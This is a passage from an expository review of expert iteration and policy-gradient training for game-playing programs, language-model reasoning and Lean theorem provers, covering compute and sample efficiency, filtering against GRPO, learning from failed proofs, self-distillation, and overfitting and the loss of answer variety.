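Wu tested these changes by removing them one at a time. The mixed searches reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1.4, and predicting the score and the control of each point reduced it by a factor of about 1.65. If the reductions multiply, all the changes together reduce it by a factor of about 9. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The rest of that gap must have other causes, probably including KataGo's use of smaller networks early in training.

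Some search effort is redundant, especially when a language model proposes the actions. In one typical NanoProof run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove, so the program discarded them. At 32% of nodes, the model had proposed the same tactic more than once. Forcing the first token to vary raised the score on miniF2F's validation problems by 2 percentage points with 16 simulations. The program also removes unnecessary steps from finished proofs before training on them, which shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

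Reusing old results saves compute. On one machine, labelling each round's data would take about 20 hours for the batch version of the Hex program, compared with about 2 hours for the online version that trained on its most recent data. Goedel-Prover also keeps its correct proofs from all rounds. Old data is less useful when the apprentice has changed a lot, which limits how much can be reused. This affects policy-gradient methods more, because their updates assume that the answers came from the current model or one close to it.

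Gholipour and colleagues divide methods for making language model training more efficient into two groups. Some reduce the time or compute that each attempt takes, for example by generating new answers while the model trains on old ones. Others reduce the number of attempts that training needs. Improving one can worsen the other. Overlapping generation with training saves time, but the model then learns from slightly outdated answers and may need more of them. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compare have reported gains of both kinds. A claim that a method generates answers twice as fast is therefore weak evidence that it halves the time or compute needed to reach a given accuracy.

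### Choosing what to work on

The compute use reported in InternLM2.5-StepProver suggests that choosing the right problems could save more compute than speeding up the search. Problems of medium difficulty are usually the most useful, because another solution to an easy problem adds little and a failed search on a hard one gives the model nothing to imitate.

The effect is easy to calculate for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of answers to the same question. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ answers get the same reward is

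$$p^k+(1-p)^k.$$

When a model samples 16 answers to a problem, the whole group is wasted if the answers are all correct or all wrong. This happens 85% of the time when the success rate is 1% or 99%, but almost never when it is 50%.

AlphaProof's matchmaker, the program that chooses its training problems, favors statements that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. According to Hubert and colleagues, these statements have a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.1 if AlphaProof has neither proved nor disproved a statement after its first 8 attempts, and to 0.001 once it proves the statement reliably. Hard statements keep a moderate weight because a later, stronger apprentice may solve them.

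The matchmaker gives each statement an initial search budget of 250 simulations and raises it by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement reaches that limit after 27 failures, which together use about 100,000 simulations. Giving all 27 attempts the full budget would use more than four times as many.

InternLM2.5-StepProver began with a quick pass of at most 10 search steps and 50 seconds per statement. It removed the statements it solved, then gradually raised the limits to 2,000 steps and an hour. After several rounds, a trained critic ranked the unsolved statements, and the search continued on only the most promising half. This saves computation if the critic is right, but it can drop statements the model would have learned the most from.

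### Training longer or searching longer

More computation can make a player stronger through longer training beforehand or a longer search for each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had networks from different stages of training play with different amounts of search. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. More training cannot reduce the search below a single evaluation.

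Whether longer training or longer search uses less total compute also depends on how much the program will be used, because training happens once and search happens on every move. At Jones's exchange rate between the two, multiplying the training compute by ten reduces the total once the planned search would take about ten times the compute of the original training. A program that will play millions of games should therefore train longer, but searching longer can use less compute for a handful of difficult problems.

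AlphaProof's extra training on variants is an extreme case of devoting compute to individual problems. At 500 TPU-days each, 160 problems would take as much compute as its main training. That is practical for an olympiad with six problems, but not for checking a large library.

The exchange rate found in Hex doesn't necessarily hold for theorem proving. Wang and colleagues varied Reaper-1's search from 512 to 8,192 simulations, with 32 attempts per problem. Sixteen times as much search raised the number of solved miniF2F problems from 188 to 195 out of 244. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising the score from 62.3% to 79.9% at the largest search budget. The two gains didn't take the same amount of compute, but they suggest that a trained prover can soon reach the point where more search of the same kind adds little.

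Counting simulations can also miss some of the compute. During Reaper-1's last stage of training, the average search tree shrank from 162 nodes to 119 on problems that the model could already solve. But the model's tactics became longer and did more work per step. The typical time Lean took to run one rose from 15 to 43 milliseconds, so finding a proof in fewer steps did not necessarily take less compute.

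## What each sample teaches

Sample efficiency measures how much the apprentice learns from each attempt, whatever the attempt costs to produce.

### Easy problems flood the data

As in ReST-EM, filtering favours the problems the apprentice already solves most often. With 64 attempts per problem, the expected number of correct attempts is 64 times the success rate. The table compares three equal-sized groups of problems.

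| Success rate | Correct attempts per problem | Chance of at least one | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | almost 100% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.6% | 0.02% |

The easiest group supplies nearly all the data. If each group has 1,000 problems, 64,000 attempts at the hardest ones produce about six examples.

Real datasets show the same skew. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a collection of model-written answers to problems from the MATH dataset. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems, but filtering had dropped more than half of them, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of the answers. Most of these problems were solvable. Given enough attempts, models found a correct answer to more than 99% of the problems in a 500-problem sample of MATH.

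A cap on correct answers per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, solves only part of this. With a cap of 4, the ratio between the first two groups falls from 50:1 to about 6:1, but the hardest group still supplies almost no examples. Another option is to give more weight to examples from harder problems, so that every solved problem has the same influence. But the apprentice then depends heavily on a few lucky solutions, and unsolved problems still have no influence.

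The program could instead keep sampling until every problem has four correct answers. On average, this takes 8 attempts per problem in the first group, 400 in the second and 40,000 in the third. This balances the data but uses nearly all the compute on the hardest problems.

One compromise is to spend the extra attempts on boundary problems, those at the edge of the model's ability, as AlphaProof's matchmaker also does. *HS-STaR* (2025) sorted problems into three levels of difficulty for a 3-billion-parameter model and gave the entire sampling budget to one level at a time. Spending it on boundary problems gave the best results on every benchmark. Without the extra attempts, training on boundary problems alone was only 0.2 points better than training on all the problems, so most of the benefit came from the additional sampling.

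### Diminishing returns in OptProver

This imbalance also helps explain why the first round of expert iteration often improves the model most. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) took the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2, which was strongest on olympiad problems, and adapted it to the mathematics of optimization. In each round, the model searched for proofs of theorems from mathlib, two textbooks and about 7,000 translated problems, then trained on the proofs it found.

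They tested it on 400 undergraduate-level theorems. After two rounds, the share proved in one attempt had risen from 13.25% to 28.75%, and the share proved in 32 attempts from 32% to 50%. The first round gave the largest gain, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues suggest that the loop quickly improves the model on easy and moderate problems, leaving the hard ones for later rounds. The calculation above is consistent with this, since hard problems supply the fewest new proofs. Part of the first gain probably also came from learning the definitions of an unfamiliar subject, which the model only had to do once.

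Training directly on formalised versions of the two textbooks, instead of on proofs from the model's own search, made the prover worse than it was at the start. The textbook proofs used different tactics from those the model already used, and it learned to write steps that were valid in Lean but didn't advance the proof. Removing the proofs that the model predicted least well reduced the damage only slightly.

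### What filtering discards

Filtering records only whether each attempt succeeded. It discards failed attempts, along with any evidence of where they went wrong, and gives a direct proof the same weight as one that took thirty unnecessary steps and barely finished within the limit. In Hex, visit shares at least show whether the choice between moves was close in the search.

On hard problems, a model could learn little from these verdicts even if it used them perfectly. A verdict carries one bit of information on average when the success rate is 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.0015 bits at 0.01%, because almost every attempt fails.

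GRPO, the policy-gradient method that DeepSeek used for R1, gets more from the same verdicts by comparing the attempts at each problem. It gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. If 32 of 64 attempts are correct, each success has a weight of 1 and each failure −1. If only one is correct, it has a weight of 7.9 and each failure −0.13.

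GRPO therefore has a form of difficulty weighting built in. The successes on the easier problem have a combined weight of 32, about four times that of the single success on the harder one, whereas under plain filtering the ratio would be 32 to 1. GRPO still gets no training signal from a problem whose attempts all fail. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes that giving every problem the same number of attempts also wastes some on easy problems, where two to four are often enough to produce both right and wrong answers.

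### Filtering against policy gradients

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of expert iteration with PPO, favoured expert iteration. It tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on two sets of school word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. In each round, expert iteration sampled 96 answers per question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and retrained the base model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller and larger model.

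| | GSM8K, after training on human solutions | GSM8K, without it | SVAMP, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41 / 48 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| Expert iteration | 48 / 53 | 31 / 40 | 58 / 69 |
| PPO | 44 / 51 | 32 / 41 | 44 / 51 |

When training started from human solutions, expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds. PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 attempts, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both runs still took about a day, partly because PPO needed more memory and generated answers more slowly. Much of the extra sampling was unnecessary. In the runs without human solutions, cutting the samples per question from 96 to 4 made expert iteration as sample-efficient as PPO on GSM8K, though it lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

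Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither expert iteration nor PPO explored much beyond what the starting model could already do. PPO's more sophisticated way of learning therefore had little chance to help.

Filtering also came close to GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The study drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems and sampled four answers to each problem it used. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain filtering averaged 52.3% over three benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. The researchers then added two techniques from PPO to filtering. One adjusts for how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer, and the other limits the size of that adjustment. This better handling of out-of-date samples raised filtering's average by 3.8 points to 56.1%. Since GRPO, which also learns from failures, scored only 0.2 points higher,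 learning from failures appeared to add very little.

The improved version of filtering learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which training on failed answers helped to prevent.

Two comparisons are less favourable to filtering. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems with eight answers per problem. For filtering, they fine-tuned each model on the best answer to each problem. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave filtering and GRPO 19,200 attempts each at the same 100 synthetic counting problems. Filtering had the advantage of 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used a published recipe almost unchanged.

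The table collects the results. The scores are percentages on different tests, so only those in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Start | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8 | 8.7 | 25.6 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 | 36.0 | 37.3 |
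| Chaudhry, easy problems | Qwen3-4B | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Chaudhry, mixed problems | Qwen3-4B | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model may have collapsed partly because the best of eight answers can still be wrong, especially when the model is weak. A version of GRPO that ignored failures also left this model worse than before training, at 17.0%, but came within two points of full GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

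Chaudhry's experiment is the cleanest of the three, and it directly shows how easy examples outnumber hard ones. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed problems but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. On hard test problems, the model solved 29% before training, 23% to 30% after filtering, and 41% to 58% after GRPO.

Those filtering runs drew all their samples from the original model, so they amount to a single round. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of filtering on the 73 problems that the model sometimes solved, which closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on those problems. The remaining gap can't all be due to training on failures, because GRPO still had about a third more attempts and took new samples from the current model 300 times instead of three. Capping the easy problems or giving hard ones more weight might have helped filtering, but the experiment did neither.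 It also covers only one artificial task and one model.

The main argument for filtering is that correct answers are safe to copy. Making a wrong answer less likely shifts its probability to other answers, many of which may also be wrong. A failed proof may contain twenty sound steps before the mistake, and a single negative reward discourages all of them. Xiong and colleagues found that learning from failures did cause harm in plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for failure. Removing the problems on which every answer was wrong gave the largest improvement of any change they tested. Filtering is also simpler to run, since many machines can collect answers independently and the training is ordinary fine-tuning.

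Failed attempts matter most when successes are rare. If 63 of 64 attempts fail, filtering leaves the model with one example to copy and no information about what to avoid. The gap was small in the study with hundreds of thousands of problems and much larger in the study with 100, so failures may be most valuable when problems are scarce. Two studies are not enough to establish that, and none of these comparisons used tree search as the expert.

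### Learning from failures inside the loop

Expert iteration can also learn from failed attempts without becoming a policy-gradient method. When a search finds a proof, OptProver uses the search tree to mark each tactic on the successful path as preferred over alternatives from the same proof state that caused an error or used up the search budget without a proof.

Some of the rejected tactics are perfectly valid. One of the benchmark's inequalities, for positive numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$, is

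$$\sum_i\left(u_i\log\frac{u_i}{v_i}-u_i+v_i\right)\ge 0.$$

Splitting off $\sum_i v_i$ is a tempting tactic because that sum is obviously positive, but the rest of the sum can be negative, so the two parts can't be proved separately. Filtering would leave this tactic out of the data, whereas training on preferences teaches the model to avoid it.

Li and colleagues added this training after two rounds of expert iteration, using a variant of DPO that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The share of theorems proved in one attempt rose from 28.75% to 37.75%, and in 32 attempts from 50% to 55.25%. Ordinary DPO reached 31% and 52%. The method may penalise some tactics that would have led to a proof with a longer search, but avoiding them can still make sense when search time is limited.

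Lean can also show where a proof first went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds this information to GRPO. Every tactic in a successful proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The method subtracts the group's success rate from each reward and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the kind of step.

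Suppose a quarter of the attempts succeed and a failed proof has its first error in the third of five tactics. The first two tactics each get −0.30 and the last three each get −0.35, while each tactic in a successful proof gets 0.75. The method still discourages the sound tactics, though slightly less than the bad ones.

The gains were correspondingly modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one prover's score on miniF2F rose by 2.5 percentage points to 59.2%, compared with 1.2 points for ordinary GRPO. The prover didn't improve on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. The split inequality shows that Lean can confirm that a step is sound, but not that it is useful.

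*Compile to Compress* trains the prover to repair its failed proofs, based on the observation that very different proofs often fail with the same error message. On PutnamBench, five kinds of message accounted for 55% of the errors in one prover's attempts. A model that learns to fix an error in one proof may therefore be able to fix it in others.

Each repair example contains the problem, a failed proof and Lean's messages, followed by an explanation and a corrected proof. For the first batch, the team paired failed and correct proofs of the same problem, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations linking them. During the expert iteration that followed, the prover generated its own repairs. The team mixed these examples with an equal number of proofs that had succeeded on the first attempt.

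With 256 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter prover originally solved 41 of PutnamBench's 660 problems. It solved 44 after training on 43,000 direct proofs. After training on 22,400 examples, half of them repairs, it solved 104, or 110 with a value model choosing which attempts to repair. The repair-trained versions also revised their proofs during the test, while the others started afresh on each attempt, so the difference reflects both the training and how they used their attempts.

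Repairing a failed proof is better than starting again only if the repair is more likely to succeed than a new attempt. On miniF2F, where the prover already solved 84.4% of the problems, repair training without the value model made no difference. Failures of a tactic for linear inequalities made up a quarter of the errors in the training data, but even after training, the prover fixed only 0.07% of such failures on hard miniF2F problems.

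A stronger model's failures can also be useful. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show the apprentice a stronger model's failed solution and ask it to find the mistake and solve the problem. During training, they gradually replace these prompts with ordinary ones. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised GRPO's average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 42.4%. The stronger model's attempts usually contained more correct reasoning before the error than the apprentice's own, which helped much less. The method therefore can't replace a stronger teacher.

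### A teacher that sees the solution

On-policy self-distillation, the method that Molfetta and colleagues used with board games, gives feedback on every token. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) applies it to reasoning problems. One language model serves as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a reference solution. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, and one version of the loss is

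$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|x,e,y_{<t}),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher, $p_\theta$ the student, $x$ the problem, $e$ the solution and $y_{<t}$ the student's answer so far.

If the student is about to add two numbers that it should subtract, the teacher can favour "subtract" at that point. A 500-token answer provides 500 such comparisons, even if it is wrong. STaR's hints also show the model the right answer, but STaR trains on the text the model writes with the hint, whereas here the student trains on text it writes without one.

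The student's own correct answers from the loop can serve as text to copy, but they may also be the best material to show the teacher. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) compared several kinds of material using the same teacher. The student scored 27.50 when the teacher was given one of the student's correct answers, 20.83 when it was given the dataset's reference solution, and 18.98 when it was given only the final answer. Removing the final result from the student's correct answer still gave 25.83, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning.

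In the board-game experiments, Molfetta and colleagues also found that self-distillation kept improving a 4-billion-parameter model's play in new games, whereas play peaked early and then declined when they fine-tuned the model directly on the search text.

The teacher's extra knowledge can also mislead the student. If the solution shows that $x=7$, the teacher may favour trying 7 immediately, and the student can learn to make such guesses without learning how to find the number. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that information specific to one problem may not transfer to a student that works without it. It also cites a study in which this kind of training made reasoning models check and correct their own work less, perhaps because a teacher that is given the answer doesn't need to check.

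## Overfitting and loss of variety

The apprentice trains on data it helped to produce, and successive rounds often reuse the same games or problems. It can overfit by memorising this data without getting better at new problems. It can also come to rely on a few kinds of solution and stop producing others, even while its accuracy on new problems rises.

### Positions that share a result

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the original AlphaGo's value network overfitted when it was first trained to predict the winner from every position in a large collection of human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner, so the network could learn to recognise each game and memorise its result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

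The team then had a policy network play itself and took one position from each game, 30 million in all. A value network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data, so the gap almost vanished. The human collection also had about 30 million positions, but if a game lasts about 200 moves, they came from only about 150,000 games, so the self-play data had about 200 times as many independent results.

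Anthony and colleagues took the same precaution in Hex, where a value network needed more than 100,000 independent samples. They stopped training once the error on held-out positions had risen three times in a row. They also used one network for both moves and values, partly to limit overfitting in the values. The search computes visit shares separately for each position, so a network can't predict them just by recognising which game the position came from.

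AlphaGo Zero could probably afford to keep every position because it trained on the latest 500,000 games.

### The same problems in every round

A language model can memorise the problems it trains on. Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on the same questions in every round and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on new ones. On MATH, most of the larger model's gain came from the first round, and its test accuracy rose only from 41.0% to 41.9% between the second and third rounds. On APPS, rounds after the first lowered accuracy on the test tasks and on HumanEval. Yet accuracy on the training questions rose steadily on both datasets.

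Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, and think APPS suffered more because it has about a third as many training problems as MATH. They didn't test this by changing the number of APPS problems. The damage was confined to similar tasks. On 23 varied reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original or slightly better.

ReST-EM restarts from the base model in each round, but memorised answers can still pass between rounds through the training data. A model that has memorised a solution is likely to write it again, the verifier accepts it, and the next model trains on it. The share of training problems solved then overstates progress, so deciding when to stop requires a separate set of problems.

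Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best results on school word problems. In ReST-EM it helped mainly on HumanEval, which suggests that it protects abilities outside the training problems. The Hex program started each new network from random parameters. That is practical for a small network, but a language model restarted this way would lose everything it had learned from ordinary text.

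### How a rare solution disappears

In the earlier example, filtering preserved the three-to-one ratio of algebra solutions to trial-and-error solutions. But the program trains on a limited sample of the correct answers, so the ratio in its training data varies by chance.

Suppose each round keeps four correct answers and the new apprentice reproduces their proportions exactly. The chance that none of the four uses trial and error is $0.75^4$, or 32%. If that happens, the apprentice stops using the method, and no later round can bring it back. Trial and error disappears within two rounds in 46% of runs and within five in 64%. Algebra disappears within five rounds in only 15% of runs.

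Larger samples protect common methods much better than rare ones. With 32 correct answers, a method with a 25% share almost never disappears in a single round, but one with a 1% share usually does.

Sampling settings can also reduce variety with each round. ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable. If a single token decides between the two methods, the share of trial and error falls from 25% to 17% after one round, 10% after two and 4% after three, even with unlimited samples. STaR always takes the most probable token, so trial and error would never enter its data.

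Policy gradients can favour the common solution even at a temperature of 1. In the simplest model, each possible answer has one adjustable score, and a higher score makes that answer more likely. The update to the score of answer $i$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i-p),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $p$ the overall success rate. If algebra succeeds 15% of the time and trial and error 5%, their updates are $0.15\times0.8=0.12$ and $0.05\times0.8=0.04$. Algebra pulls ahead, and the next update starts from the wider gap. Expert iteration begins with the same step, but it continues training on a fixed batch, which draws the apprentice back towards the three-to-one ratio in that batch.

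In a real network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others, so an apprentice may relearn trial and error from another problem. Restarting from the base model can also restore some of that method's original probability. The calculations show how variety can disappear, but they don't predict how fast it will in practice.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured the loss of variety when GPT-2 was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own text, sampled at a temperature of 1, with no check on quality. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words had 24% fewer distinct words than at the start. But the most common word made up a smaller share of the text, so a measure based mainly on common words would have shown variety increasing.

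An apprentice that favors too few moves can guide search poorly. After policy-gradient training, AlphaGo's policy network won more than 80% of its games against the earlier version trained on human games, but the search played better with the earlier version as its prior. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

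### Higher pass@1, lower pass@k

When the expert samples 32 answers per question, only questions with at least one correct answer supply training data. The share of training questions that meet this condition is pass@32. If the apprentice's answers become less varied, this share can fall and weaken the next expert, even if the apprentice's first attempts are more often correct.

Suppose that before training, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. The second problem needs trial and error, but training on the first teaches the model to use algebra. After training, its success rate is 90% on the first problem and zero on the second.

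| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the original overtakes it at seven attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains real results of this kind in the same way: training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others.

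If training had left the second problem at 2%, the original model would never have overtaken the trained one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in general, the original model overtakes the trained one if and only if training lowers the success rate on hard problems that the original occasionally solved. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which here means policy-gradient training with an automatic check.

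### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one attempt per problem, but fell behind them when given tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a run on 2,000 problems, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

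With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. Results were similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

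Less random output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do but adds no new reasoning. The evidence for greater reliability is strong. It is harder to show that training adds nothing new, because pass@256 can fall even when the trained model solves some problems the base model couldn't, as long as it fails on a larger number that the base model could solve.

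*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. A second experiment updated the model only on problems it had solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Using only problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while using problems with more successes could lower it. The loss of variety may therefore come largely from continued training on problems the model already solves.

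*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training kept the trained model ahead of the base model even at large $k$. It treats this result and that of Yue and colleagues as two cases of the same theorem, which differ in whether training lowers the model's chance of solving hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already does well but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

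### Measurements in expert iteration

Expert iteration has shown less of this loss than reinforcement learning, although the tests have been shorter. The evidence includes ReST-EM's gains at every $k$ and results from Havrilla and colleagues, who measured both one attempt and 96 attempts on GSM8K. The table gives their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in percent.

| Training | 1 attempt | 96 attempts |
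|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, 2 passes | 36 | 76 |
| Human solutions, 4 passes | 41 | 72 |
| Expert iteration, 2 rounds | 48 | 80 |
| PPO | 44 | 77 |

Training for four passes over the human solutions instead of two improved accuracy on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 96 attempts. It also cut the average number of different correct solutions per training question from 3.7 to 2.9, so training on a fixed set of human answers can reduce a model's variety too. Expert iteration improved both scores, which Havrilla and colleagues attribute to the new and more varied answers it generates. But at 96 attempts it leads the four-pass model by 8 points and the two-pass model by only 4, so part of the gain comes from avoiding overtraining on the human solutions.

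Havrilla and colleagues found that the variety of their model's solutions rose for the first two rounds of expert iteration and then fell. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own correct answers, and saw variety decline steadily over more rounds. On GSM8K, Llama 2 improved from 41.6% to 53.9% over five rounds. Across their tests, accuracy generally levelled off after four or five rounds, while performance fell on kinds of problem outside the training data. Wu, Li and Liu continued from the latest model in each round, whereas Havrilla and colleagues restarted from the base model, which may explain part of the difference.

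None of this rules out a loss at larger $k$. In several of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model overtook the trained model only after a hundred or more attempts.

The most direct comparison with reinforcement learning comes from *ProofOptimizer* (2025), in which Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten formal proofs in Lean. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and Lean checked them. The model then trained on the shortest valid version of each proof if it was at least 20% shorter than the original.

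After two rounds of expert iteration, Gu and colleagues trained one version of the model for a third round and another with a variant of GRPO, using the fraction of the proof removed as the reward. The table gives the average percentage reduction in proof length for one attempt and for the best of 32.

| Version | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
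|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| After 1 round | 33.4 | 67.0 | 5.2 | 22.5 |
| After 2 rounds | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| After 3 rounds | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| 2 rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Every round of expert iteration improved all four scores. Reinforcement learning was much better with a single attempt, but with 32 attempts on PutnamBench it did worse than its starting model. The simple calculation above would predict this, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The two methods also used different rewards, and the comparison doesn't control for computation.

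Which model is better depends on how people will use it. Gu and colleagues got their strongest results with the expert-iteration model, by repeatedly sampling many shortened versions of a proof and continuing from the shortest. After eight such steps, miniF2F proofs were 87.9% shorter on average and PutnamBench proofs were 57.2% shorter.

### Keeping the data varied

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates. If a problem's correct answers are 24 copies of one solution and 8 of another, deduplication leaves one of each and gives the rarer solution equal weight. Polu and colleagues found this important for stability in their Lean prover. Deduplication works less well for written reasoning, where two answers can use the same method in different words and both be kept.

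Xin and colleagues designed BFS-Prover-V2's filter to drop the tactics that the model finds least and most surprising. The least surprising are obvious steps, such as routine simplifications, and more training on them would mostly reinforce the model's existing habits. When the team examined examples of the most surprising tactics, they were often needlessly complicated, such as a powerful general tactic with many extra arguments used on an easy goal. Dropping these could also reduce variety by removing a rare but useful method.

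Filtering didn't prevent plateaus, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the model becoming set in one style of proof. When progress stalls, they therefore have the prover redo the old problems, and it often finds shorter proofs. They then apply a stricter version of the filter, which discards a much larger share of the tactics. The remaining data replaces all the old data, and they train a new model on it for three passes, starting from a general pretrained checkpoint.

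After each retraining, the new model initially scored lower on miniF2F than the old one but overtook it after further rounds. No experiment separates the effect of the fresh start from the effects of the shorter proofs and the stricter filter. Shorter proofs probably account for some of the gain. In a preliminary test, Gu and colleagues found that training on shortened proofs rather than the originals improved a prover's miniF2F result by 2%.

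Mixing human data into every batch keeps rare methods from disappearing from the training data. If a tenth of each batch is human solutions, and half of those use trial and error, then at least 5% of the data will always show that method. Srivastava cites a proof that a model retrained on its own output, sampled at a temperature other than 1, eventually degenerates unless each round adds enough fresh data. The proof doesn't cover training with a verifier.

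AlphaProof used 10% human proofs in each batch, but Hubert and colleagues don't report a comparison showing how much this helped. Human data can also do harm, as the textbook proofs did in OptProver.

Another approach is to protect the problems most at risk. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common. Its method, PBA, uses the base model's attempts to identify problems of the second kind and preserve variety in the model's answers to them. Most of its advantage over ordinary training came from retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. PBA relies on rough estimates from a limited number of attempts, so it can leave some at-risk problems unprotected.

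Fresh problems address both memorisation and narrowing, since the model can't repeat an old solution. But *R-Diverse* (2026) warns that when one model writes problems for another, the questions can look different while requiring the same skills. Its method compares each new question with a store of earlier ones by the skills needed to solve it. Questions within a round became less repetitive, and the model writing them kept a wider range than the one in R-Zero, whose output had narrowed.

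## When the check is flawed or the judge is a person

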